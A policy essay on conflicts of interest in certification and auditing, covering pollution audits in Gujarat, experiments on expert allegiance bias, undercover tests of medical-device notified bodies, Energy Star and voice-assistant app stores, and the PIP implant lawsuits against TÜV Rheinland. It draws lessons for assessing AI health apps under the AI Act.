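Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some indication of what the separate changes did. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also became more accurate at control plants, where the plant still chose and paid them, which suggests that back-checks can help even without the other changes.

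A reform in Italy comes closer to testing assignment alone. In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' budgets and began assigning auditors at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compares towns that switched earlier with towns that switched later. Budget surpluses and debt repayments improved and stayed better, mainly because towns collected more tax. The gains were largest where mayors had held the most influence over auditors, as one would expect if independence caused them. The gains were also larger where auditors had more expertise, so random assignment that ignores expertise may lose some of the benefit. However, Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, which are only indirect evidence that audits became more truthful.

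The Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its own audits in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar those with financial ties to a project (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But they leave payment to later guidelines and do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). Adoption suggests that the reform is practical, but it doesn't replicate the experiment, because a rule that applies to everyone leaves no control group.

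### Bias without an intention to deceive

An auditor who makes up a reading knows it is false, but a reviewer of a symptom checker has to make judgements, such as whether a vague answer about chest pain is dangerous, and could favour the client without noticing. Experiments with forensic experts test whether this happens.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files. The experts believed the consultation was real. A lawyer met them for about 15 minutes, claiming to represent the prosecution to some and the defence to others. All of them then scored the same offenders, and their fee did not depend on the scores.

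The experts used two standard instruments. On the Psychopathy Checklist, which leaves a good deal to the assessor's judgement, those who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations higher, depending on the case. On the more standardised Static-99R, the gap was only 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations and was not statistically significant (Short, 2024, *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*). Allegiance therefore seems to matter more where the rules leave more room for judgement.

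The gap on the Psychopathy Checklist averaged about three points, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. A score of 30 on the checklist usually marks an offender as dangerous. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert gave the offender a score more than six points higher than the defence's. Normal disagreement would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs.

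The random assignment matters because lawyers normally choose their experts. In an earlier study of 23 trials in Texas, Murrie and colleagues found an even larger gap of 1.03 standard deviations, but the lawyers might have chosen experts who already favored their side. Random assignment ruled out that explanation in the 2013 experiment, so the hiring itself must have caused the difference, though some experts showed no bias.

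It is harder to show that the bias was unconscious. Some experts may have skewed their scores on purpose, hoping for more work. When the experts later saw how their scores compared with the others', they tended to think that other kinds of experts were the ones vulnerable to bias. That fits unconscious bias, but experts who had cheated might also have blamed others.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, give better evidence on this point. In their first experiment, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm each read five ambiguous cases and decided whether a company's accounts followed the accounting rules. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, a little under 0.4 standard deviations, but no real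 client or money was involved. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen and the consent form told them the study was about auditor independence and bias.

The second experiment put ordinary volunteers in the roles of a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. The 56 agents first advised their clients and then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate was close enough to one from a panel of experts, who had put the value at $14 million, so skewing it could only lose them money. Even so, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, although those estimates averaged $4.2 million below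 the experts'.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference. Agents on a fixed fee were also biased, as they were in a third experiment in which every agent had a fixed fee. But the second experiment had only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The results therefore don't establish that central payment is pointless as long as an assessor still feels that it works for the client.

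Moore and colleagues argue that heavier penalties cannot remove a bias people do not know they have, but in Gujarat the same firms became much more truthful once their incentives changed. I think the two findings are compatible, since the Gujarat auditors reported measurements and the volunteers gave opinions. People can stop inventing readings much more easily than they can stop seeing a case from the client's side. A $3 reward is also a weak test of what a large fine or the loss of a licence would do.

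### Later experiments on allegiance

Later studies have given less consistent results. In a 2016 experiment by McAuliff and Arter, which Short reviews, 25 experts read a police interview with a child and took their own side's view mainly when the interview was not blatantly flawed. Short's own experiment, with 82 participants, also found allegiance in judgements of whether police had coerced a suspect. But *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two groups of researchers who used the same case materials and the same letters from lawyers, and only one group found the bias.

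In an experiment published in April 2026, Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge an ambiguous allegation of child abuse. Which side had hired them made no significant difference to how credible they found the allegation, but it had a small effect on which evidence they considered most important. An assessor's verdict can therefore look neutral even when the reasoning favours the client.

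Attempts to reduce the bias through training have mostly failed. Short reminded participants of an expert's duty to be impartial, and Otzipka and Volbert asked participants to compare rival explanations in a structured table. Neither method measurably reduced allegiance. Both studies were small (Short's test had 38 participants), so they could have missed a modest benefit, but they give little reason to rely on codes of conduct alone.

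### What carries over to AI applications

Pollution has an agreed measurement and a legal limit. Two careful people with the right equipment will get roughly the same figure for the dust in a chimney. A back-check can therefore expose a false reading, and it is fair to pay auditors according to how closely their readings match the back-check.

The safety of a chatbot often has no such measure. Suppose one assessor asks the symptom checker 300 questions about common complaints and passes it, while a back-checker asks 300 questions about rare emergencies and fails it. Both may be honest, and their disagreement isn't evidence against either of them until someone settles which questions to ask and how many dangerous answers are too many. Paying assessors for accuracy before then would reward them for guessing the back-checker's opinions.

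Some parts of the job are easier to check. Doctors agree that an app should send someone with crushing chest pain to emergency care, and a back-checker can test the app on that case a hundred times. Software is also easier to recheck than a factory, whose emissions change from day to day, as long as both assessors test the same version with the same settings. But a developer who knows the questions in advance could tune the app to them, just as the Gujarat plants, which knew the audit dates, could run their filters on those days.

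Random assignment can reveal bias even when nobody knows the right answer. Murrie and colleagues gave many experts the same files and randomly chose which side each would work for, so they did not need to know how dangerous each offender really was. A regulator could likewise give one app to 40 assessors, tell a randomly chosen half that the developer had hired them and the rest that a patients' group had, and compare the verdicts. A consistent gap would show that the verdicts depended on who the assessors believed had hired them, although it would not show which group was right.

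None of these experiments tested self-declaration, because every assessor came from outside the organisation under review. If a 15-minute meeting can shift an expert's scores, years of employment could plausibly shift them more, but that is an extrapolation. Assigning apps by lottery also wouldn't make a provider's employees independent, since they work for the provider whichever app they assess.

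The fall in emissions may be the hardest result to reproduce. The Gujarat regulator had cut off the power or water of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had reason to fear a bad report. A more truthful assessment of a symptom checker app would make it safer only if a bad result had consequences for the developer, such as removal from the store or a recall.

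## Undercover tests of certifiers and app stores

Undercover testers can find false approvals without the back-checks that Gujarat needed. They invent a product with a fault they already know about, submit it as an ordinary customer would, and see whether it passes.

Undercover tests that submit only defective products can detect wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals. A certifier that refused every application would get a perfect score, so testers would also have to submit sound products to learn how often those are rejected. Testers also tend to pick certifiers they already suspect. The certifier's decision seldom reveals its motive, unless someone explains it on hidden camera.

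### A fictitious hip and 14 notified bodies

In 2012, the medical journal BMJ and the newspaper The Daily Telegraph invented a hip replacement, the Changi TMH, and a Chinese company that wanted to sell it in Europe. The hip's ball and socket were both metal, as in a real implant that had left the market in 2010 for safety reasons. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), which carried the BMJ's press release, the reporters disclosed the fault in their dossier, including tests in which the hip produced potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

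The reporters presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked what certification would cost. Only four raised concerns about the implant, according to the website Mesh Medical Device News Desk. The BMJ's editor, Godlee (2012), writes in *Undercover action* that the reporters eventually submitted the dossier to one body. It was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. The body was in Slovakia, where the reporters also paid a processing fee.

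Accounts of the other 13 bodies differ, though none of the 14 issued a certificate. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, from a Czech body whose fee depended on whether the application passed. The German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief's *Die Zulassung von Medizinprodukten in Europa* (2012) says that the reporters applied to all 14 and that at least two were preparing an approval. Godlee's count of one full application is probably right, because her journal ran the investigation.

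The reporters mostly heard sales pitches. The notified bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates, with price quotes ranging from €2,750 to €50,000. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told them that ITC was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. EVPU, in Slovakia, was prepared to "cross the line" and advise the company whose product it would assess, which EU rules forbid.

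The frankest conversations took place in Asia. The Daily Telegraph's *Faulty medical implants investigation* (2012) describes a meeting in Seoul with ITC's local partner, which quoted $17,000 for certification and another $12,000 for consultancy from a supposedly separate firm. An employee later admitted that the same people worked for both. He also in effect described the approval inequality, saying he thought the European system was easier than the American one because manufacturers pay the notified bodies, which therefore want applications to succeed.

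The partner's manager said that no client had ever been turned down, and a firm in Hong Kong that worked with another Slovak body claimed a success rate of 100%. These claims have limits as evidence. The Hong Kong firm's representative was trying to win a customer, and he said he reviewed each file before it reached the notified body, so some faults may have been corrected first. ITC Korea later called the Seoul meeting "simply a private talk" and conceded that its staff may have said some things that were wrong or exaggerated.

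Hungary's health authority investigated the country's notified bodies. According to the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources, the bodies had known about the hip's risks and told the reporters about them. The ministry also said they had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little data on the device. This is compatible with the BMJ's account, since the full application went to Slovakia, but it undercuts the broader claim that Hungarian bodies were willing to certify the hip.

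SGS, a certification company whose Budapest office the reporters had visited, said its technical review would have caught the problem and the hip would never have received a CE marking, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. SGS may be right. A friendly sales meeting doesn't show how a certification body would assess a device, and nobody can say what reviewers would have done at bodies that never received an application.

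The defence doesn't work for the Slovak body. The hip's fault was in its design, which the body accepted with the dossier in hand. A factory visit would have exposed the hoax, because there was no factory, but a real company with the same bad design and a clean, well-run factory could have passed that stage too.

One application per body is a very small sample. A body that wrongly accepted only one such dossier in 20 would have a 5% chance of accepting the one it received. The 14 bodies were also not typical of the 78 notified bodies operating at the time, since the reporters concentrated on eastern Europe. But the typical body hardly matters to a manufacturer, because a certificate from one EU country is valid in all the others. A company with a bad product needs to find only one lenient assessor, and the reporters searched much as such a company would.

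Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, replied in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015) that the system had met its objectives but needed better implementation. Its members had agreed to make their voluntary code of conduct compulsory. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012) reported that Britain's regulator and the European Commission both acknowledged weaknesses. The Commission had proposed new rules a month before the articles appeared, so the hip did not prompt that proposal.

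### A mandarin net as a surgical implant

A few years later, Jet Schouten, a reporter for the Dutch consumer programme Radar, ran a cruder test using the net from a bag of mandarins. Women had written to the programme about severe pain from vaginal mesh, a plastic implant that holds the pelvic organs in place after a prolapse. In *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed five years after* (2023), an interview by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), Schouten describes buying the mandarins, cutting up the net and photographing it as a new mesh.

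Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, wrote the dossier. It contained a fake literature review and falsely claimed that the net was equivalent to meshes already on sale, according to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?*, which dates the test to 2015. Officials at TÜV Austria, a notified body, looked through the dossier on hidden camera and foresaw "no problem" with a CE marking, the English newspaper Wisbech Standard reported.

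The claim of equivalence was well chosen, because a new mesh without trials of its own would not have looked unusual. Health officials in Germany and Denmark estimated in 2016 that European regulators had no clinical data on about 90% of the highest-risk devices, because assessors had judged them similar enough to existing products. The figure comes from an email quoted in ICIJ's *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On Safety*.

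SNITEM, the French association of device manufacturers, objected that the net never received a CE marking, never went on sale and won only the right to a review. One of its directors told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien (*Polémique sur les DM le SNITEM répond*) that the file would not have survived the first five minutes of an audit. The association represents companies that depend on the system, but its facts are correct, and popular accounts often wrongly describe the net as approved.

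The net test is therefore weaker evidence than the hip test. In Slovakia, a notified body took a fee, reviewed a design and committed to approving it on conditions. In Austria, officials made an encouraging remark to a prospective customer. The remark is still alarming because they had the dossier in front of them, but it doesn't show what a full assessment would have found. Lenzer (2018) reports in *Medical device industry* that the test nevertheless inspired the Implant Files, an investigation of medical devices by 252 journalists in 36 countries.

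### Energy Star before and after outside testing

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for products that use less energy than their competitors. Until 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy, which ran the program, granted the label to most products based on efficiency figures reported by the manufacturers themselves. This was closer to self-declaration than to certification by a notified body.

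The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star certification between June 2009 and March 2010. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four bogus companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The companies then submitted 20 products that met the criteria on paper but did not exist. The programme approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

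The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a room air cleaner pictured on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. A computer monitor was approved within 30 minutes. When officials doubted the figures for a dehumidifier, they asked the bogus company to confirm them by email, and it did.

Four of the 20 products belonged to categories that required some verification by an outsider, which allows a comparison within the test:

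| | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maker's own figures accepted | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

If the requirement had made no difference, a split in approvals this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Counting the three undecided products as approved gives about the same result. But GAO did not assign the requirement at random, and products that need outside tests may get closer attention for other reasons.

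The details support the simpler explanation. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after asking the designated testing organisation, which had never tested it. They rejected a light bulb because no designated laboratory had certified it. For the air cleaner, they asked the maker whether it met an outside laboratory's safety standard and took its word. Outside verification worked when officials checked with the outside organisation.

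Neither agency was selling certificates, and nobody was checking, so the false approvals can be explained without a profit motive. The EPA still had some stake in approving products, though it earned no money from doing so. Its own inspector general concluded in 2010 that the programme tried to maximise the number of qualified products at the expense of identifying the most efficient ones, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011).

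Officials replied that other safeguards applied after a product went on sale, such as spot checks, tests by competitors and the threat of prosecution for false statements. GAO did not test any of these. Competitors had complained about some LG refrigerators, and the Department of Energy later ordered LG to remove the label from them. The threat of prosecution was weaker, since the forms cited the wrong title of the US Code. Even so, real manufacturers risk more by lying than government investigators do. The test measured how easily a dishonest company could get the label, not how many companies were dishonest.

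Since 1 January 2011, new products have needed a certificate from an outside body that the EPA recognises, based on tests in a recognised laboratory. The two agencies had agreed on laboratory testing in September 2009, six months before GAO published the findings of its sting, and were finalising their plans when the findings came out, so the sting was not the origin of this change.

The new system is not fully independent of manufacturers. A manufacturer's own laboratory can still do the testing if a certification body witnesses or supervises it, according to EPA's *Laboratory Resources*. Manufacturers complained about the cost of certification, and some told GAO they might take part less. However, certification bodies must arrange repeat tests on at least 10% of certified models, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Testing and Verification*, and the government runs further tests. GAO's 2011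 review relied on documents and interviews and did not submit new bogus products, so it does not show how many would have passed under the new rules.

### Amazon and Google as judges of their own stores

Amazon and Google each let outside developers write applications for their voice assistants, Alexa and Google Assistant. Each company wrote the rules for its store, reviewed the applications and decided which ones customers could use. The AI provider whose store carries the symptom checker is in a similar position.

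In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues at Clemson University report testing Amazon's and Google's stores over 15 months. They submitted 234 applications to Amazon that deliberately broke its content or privacy rules, and Amazon certified all of them. Google certified 148 of the 381 submitted to it, or 39%.

The researchers classed 29 of the policy requirements as high-risk, because violating them could expose people to harmful content or leak their personal information. To protect reviewers and the public, they put warnings in front of the worst content and removed the violations once an application passed. A few customers enabled the applications while they were in the store, but the researchers' usage data indicated that none were harmed.

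Both companies acknowledged the findings. Amazon said it had added certification checks, and Google said it would keep improving its processes. Google also removed a problematic application the researchers had reported, fixed a separate vulnerability and paid them a reward. The figures describe the stores before those changes and do not measure either company's current review process.

Amazon approved every rule-breaking application in the test, but most of the children's Alexa applications already on sale appeared to follow the rules. Cheng and colleagues tried out 755 of them and found 31 that did not, about 4%. In the equivalent Google category they found one in 114. The researchers may have missed some violations, and Amazon may have removed others after complaints. If Amazon's review stopped nothing, most applications would still comply, because most developers do not set out to break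 the rules. Customers were relying mainly on the developers' good behaviour, though a survey of 203 users in the same study suggested that they believed the company was protecting them.

Both companies had a conflict of interest, but Google's false approval rate was 39% and the other company's was 100%. Something other than the conflict must account for much of that gap, perhaps the effort each company put into its reviews or the different sets of applications they received. Google's rate is still worrying, but it suggests that a company can reject most bad applications to its own store when it tries.

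### Comparing the tests

| Test | Certifier | Who pays the certifier | Products submitted | Products approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious hip, 2012 | 14 notified bodies approached, one full application confirmed | The maker | 1 | 0 (design accepted, approval promised on conditions) |
| Mandarin net, about 2015 | TÜV Austria | The maker | 1, shown at a meeting | 0 ("no problem" foreseen) |
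| Energy Star, 2009–10 | Two US agencies, mostly on the maker's word | The US government | 20 | 15 |
| Alexa, published 2020 | Amazon | Amazon | 234 | 234 |
| Google Assistant, published 2020 | Google | Google | 381 | 148 |

Differences between the tests make the table's last column misleading. Notified bodies approved nothing, but the reporters stopped long before a certificate was due, while GAO and the Clemson researchers continued to a final decision. Some faults were also harder to spot, since a reviewer needs some medical knowledge to worry about metal ions but none to question a petrol-powered alarm clock. Only comparisons within a single test, such as between the two halves of the Energy Star sample, deserve some trust.

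None of the five tests varied what the certifier stood to gain, so their results can't show how many of the false approvals were due to money. A test of an AI provider's store could vary this. Researchers might build 40 symptom checkers that all tell people with crushing chest pain to rest at home, then randomly choose 20 to sell for €10 a month and offer the rest free. If the provider approved clearly more of the paid apps, its income would be the likely reason. Another 20 apps that gave sound advice would show how often the provider rejected good products.

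Such a test would be difficult to run. Reviewers might notice 40 similar apps, so the researchers would have to disguise the similarities without making one group look more professional than the other. They would have to withdraw each app as soon as it passed, before a patient could ask it for medical advice. They would also need either the provider's permission, which could alert the reviewers, or legal protection for breaking terms of use that forbid such tests.

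## The PIP breast implants and their certifier

Unlike the fake hip and the mandarin net, the silicone breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, reached patients. Hundreds of thousands of women received them under certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a notified body in Cologne. Many of the women sued TÜV, so judges and criminal investigators have examined its audits far more closely than outsiders usually can. The case shows in some detail how a certifier missed a fraud for more than seven years, though a single case can't show how often certifiers fail.

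### What TÜV Rheinland assessed

PIP hired TÜV in October 1997. Under the EU's medical device directive of 1993, the manufacturer chose its notified body, which then audited the manufacturer's quality system. TÜV approved PIP's system that same month and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007.

In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class, so TÜV also had to examine their design. PIP submitted its design dossier on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate 19 days later, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court. The dossier specified a silicone gel made by the American company Nusil.

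Neither task required TÜV to test finished implants. Its auditors checked that PIP had proper procedures for buying, storing and using the approved gel, and returned from time to time to see whether staff followed them. The two sides in a German lawsuit agreed that TÜV had made eight visits before December 2008 and had announced every one in advance. Only three (November 2003, November 2004 and March 2006) took place after PIP had started using a different gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports 13 visits over the longer period from October 1997 to January 2010. The auditors found no breach of the rules on any of them.

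### The unapproved gel

From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap gel of its own, made from industrial silicone not approved for use in the human body. Before each announced visit by TÜV or the French authorities, staff switched production back to the Nusil gel and hid all traces of PIP's own gel. They also deleted purchases of the unapproved materials from the company's computer records.

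They did not alter the Nusil purchase figures, however, and those were enough to expose PIP. Purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel. That year it made about 20,000 implants of the certified type, as many as in the previous three years together. Comparing the two figures would have shown that PIP was putting something else in the implants. The appeal court of Aix-en-Provence called the mismatch obvious in its press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

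The implants had been rupturing unusually often, and the French medical devices regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. TÜV suspended its certificates, and PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. A criminal court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison, and he died in 2019.

PIP sold nearly a million implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at 400,000, most of them in Latin America, though it had earlier given 300,000. Both figures are rough, and some of these women probably received the approved gel. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France had their implants removed, and 7,500 of those had suffered a rupture, leak, infection or other complication, according to an official count in 2015.

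### Whether a certifier owes anything to patients

The women had a clear case against PIP, but PIP had no money. Its insurance covered only harm in France and the French overseas territories, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2020 that this limit did not discriminate by nationality (Neumann, *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*). Women in other countries therefore had even more reason to sue TÜV. Euronews (2021) reported that one of TÜV's lawyers suggested they were scapegoating the company because it was solvent.

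TÜV had a contract with PIP but not with the patients. If TÜV did its certification work badly, PIP was the only party with an obvious right to complain, and it had strong reasons not to.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants fitted in Germany on 1 December 2008 and removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. They reasoned that TÜV's work served to get PIP's products onto the market, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough unless something looked suspicious. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, then asked the EU court what the directive required.

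The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called Schmitt, held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect without notice, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. The directive said that notified bodies "may" make unannounced visits, and the court left them some discretion over when to do so. Unannounced inspections became compulsory only later.

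But a notified body also had to suspend or withdraw certificates that were no longer justified. The court reasoned that this obligation would be a "dead letter" if a notified body could ignore signs of trouble. Notified bodies therefore had "a duty to be alert" and had to take all the steps necessary when there was evidence that a device might not comply.

The court disagreed with the lower German courts on the position of patients. It held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who end up using the devices. But this did not give those people a right to compensation, because the directive did not regulate liability. National law determines whether a careless notified body has to pay.

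The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (2017), found it puzzling that a notified body must make unannounced visits once it has evidence of a problem, when such visits are one of the best ways to get that evidence. A certifier that checks very little may therefore never find the evidence that would require it to check more.

### The German courts

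Schmitt lost her case on 22 June 2017. In its judgment, *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had no reason for suspicion before December 2008. Schmitt's lawyers had cited a US warning from 2001, but it concerned saltwater-filled implants, and TÜV had learned of it only in 2011. A British report from 2000 dealt with soya oil fillings. The court also rejected the argument that the danger of breast implants was itself a warning sign, because the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Schmitt* had set no stricter duty for the highest risk class.

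Procedure also affected the outcome. Schmitt's lawyers had filed a long report by the French regulator but did not discuss its contents in the lower courts. By the time they relied on the details, it was too late to introduce them.

A second case went better for the patients' side. A health insurer wanted TÜV to reimburse the €50,287.15 it had spent on further operations for 26 women. On 27 February 2020, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled out a claim based on TÜV's contract with PIP (*Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen*, 2020). PIP had signed the contract to gain market access, and nothing suggested that it wanted to give patients rights under it.

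But German tort law also makes people liable if they negligently break a law intended to protect others, and the court held that the rules for notified bodies were such a law. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which had not yet examined whether TÜV had broken those rules. German law therefore allows patients to sue a notified body, but neither judgment made TÜV pay anything.

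### The French courts

French courts reached contradictory decisions for ten years:

| Date | Court | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable; €3,000 each to 1,700 women as a provisional payment | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
| 2 July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No fault by TÜV | Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence |
| 20 January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable in two further cases; €3,000 each | Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence |
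| 10 October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 decision overturned | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Claims rejected | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
| 11 February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV liable; €3,000 each to 13,456 women, with 6,205 others turned away | Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable, but only from September 2006 | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
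| 25 May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Breach of duty confirmed; most other questions sent to Lyon | Cour de cassation |

TÜV paid €5.8 million after the first judgment, but the 2015 decision required the women to pay their compensation back (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). The 2017 judgments then ordered TÜV to provide €60 million for about 20,000 women (Medical Xpress).

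According to TÜV's own summary of the judgment, given to Yeo (2015) for *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*, the 2015 court thought that TÜV could not have found the fraud however hard it looked, partly because PIP had falsified its accounts. The later courts knew more precisely what PIP had falsified. It had deleted the unapproved purchases, but the records for the Nusil gel were genuine.

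TÜV's auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The courts found that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department on visits between November 2004 and February 2009. The Cour de cassation agreed in 2023 that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly, which should have led TÜV to visit without warning. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the other gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it.

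The German and French courts both applied Schmitt, but to different facts. In Germany, the parties agreed that TÜV had not regularly checked business records, and the court saw nothing that should have prompted TÜV to do so. The French judges found that auditors had visited the purchasing department and missed the evidence there. On those findings, TÜV should have uncovered the fraud in November 2004, four years before Schmitt's operation.

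In *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, the law firm Jones Day concludes that TÜV became liable because it had said it audited the records and had failed to notice the discrepancy. If so, a notified body might reduce its legal risk by auditing less. Under a stricter rule, liability would depend on which records a competent auditor ought to check, whether or not this one checked them.

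The 2023 decision left open which women TÜV has to compensate. The Aix court had held it responsible for implants sold from April 2001, which made no sense if the fraud began in late 2002 and the missed warning came in November 2004. The Cour de cassation also struck down the Paris court's starting date of September 2006, which had excluded several hundred women, and the Versailles court's decision against more than 200 women in Sweden. All these questions went to the appeal court in Lyon.

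The Cour de cassation confirmed on 31 January and 5 June 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) cite both decisions in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, and Chambers' next edition, *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), still relies on them for the current law.

Final compensation may be much higher than the provisional payments of €3,000 each, which come to about €40 million for the 13,456 women in the Aix cases. The first 13 women to get individual awards received between €7,000 and just over €37,000, or €16,555 on average, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all the women in the Aix cases received that average, TÜV would owe them about €223 million, though the first 13 may not be typical.

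### TÜV Rheinland's defence

TÜV Rheinland filed a criminal complaint against PIP, and French courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV as well as deceiving patients. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive paperwork, including batch production records, that described the use of the approved gel.

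TÜV also argues that its job was to verify procedures, not to test products or look for criminals. The Schmitt judgment supports much of this. The director of the trade association Team-NB told Yeo that an audit of two or three days a year could hardly be expected to detect a concealed fraud. She added that making notified bodies liable for their clients' crimes would require so much insurance that it would threaten their survival. She had an interest in saying this because her members would pay for that insurance, but notified bodies that could not get insurance would not protect patients either.

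In the French proceedings, TÜV argued that the gap in the purchases was harder to see at the time than it looks now. PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil products, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the year's production needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV said that nobody had reason to do this, because until late 2009 PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers'.

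This argument would be strong for a 20% shortfall in purchases, but it is much weaker for a year with none. Old stock could in principle explain such a year, but PIP had also been buying less since 2002 while its production rose. One question to the supplier would have settled the matter.

### Deception, a narrow mandate or a commercial motive

The evidence that PIP deceived its auditors is overwhelming, and the deception explains why they saw nothing wrong when they walked through the factory. But PIP left one set of accurate records in a department the auditors visited, so deception doesn't fully explain why they missed the problem.

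The narrow mandate explains another part of the failure. TÜV tested no implants and announced its visits because the directive allowed it to. A notified body with no interest in pleasing its client might have done the same to save time and money. But the directive also allowed unannounced visits, and it didn't excuse auditors from comparing two figures when they had already chosen to look at purchasing.

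The case for a commercial motive is mostly circumstantial. PIP chose TÜV and could have switched to another certifier. A surprise inspection would have cost TÜV money and might have driven away a customer, while the benefit would have gone to patients, who paid TÜV nothing. In 2004 it was also unclear whether a notified body could owe patients anything, so the loss L in the approval inequality must have looked small. These incentives gave TÜV a reason not to inspect closely, but they don't show that any auditor acted on it. The French courts based liability on carelessness and made no finding that TÜV had acted to protect its fee.

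PIP's cover-up also fooled French government inspectors, who earned nothing from the company. This suggests that money was not the main reason TÜV missed the deception. The comparison is imperfect because the inspectors were not auditing PIP's purchasing department year after year as TÜV was, but it shows that a good enough deception can succeed without a conflict of interest.

The record therefore supports the explanation that PIP deceived its certifier, which had a narrow mandate and checked PIP's purchases carelessly. A commercial motive is also possible, but proving it would take evidence such as internal messages about keeping PIP as a customer, or a pattern of stricter audits for clients who brought in less money.

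### Liability under the AI Act

In *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, Winau, Kaiser and colleagues apply the PIP judgments to the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They expect the same result as in Schmitt. The Act is meant to protect people affected by AI, but national law determines whether someone harmed by a wrongly certified system can claim compensation from the notified body, so a claim could succeed in one member state and fail in another.

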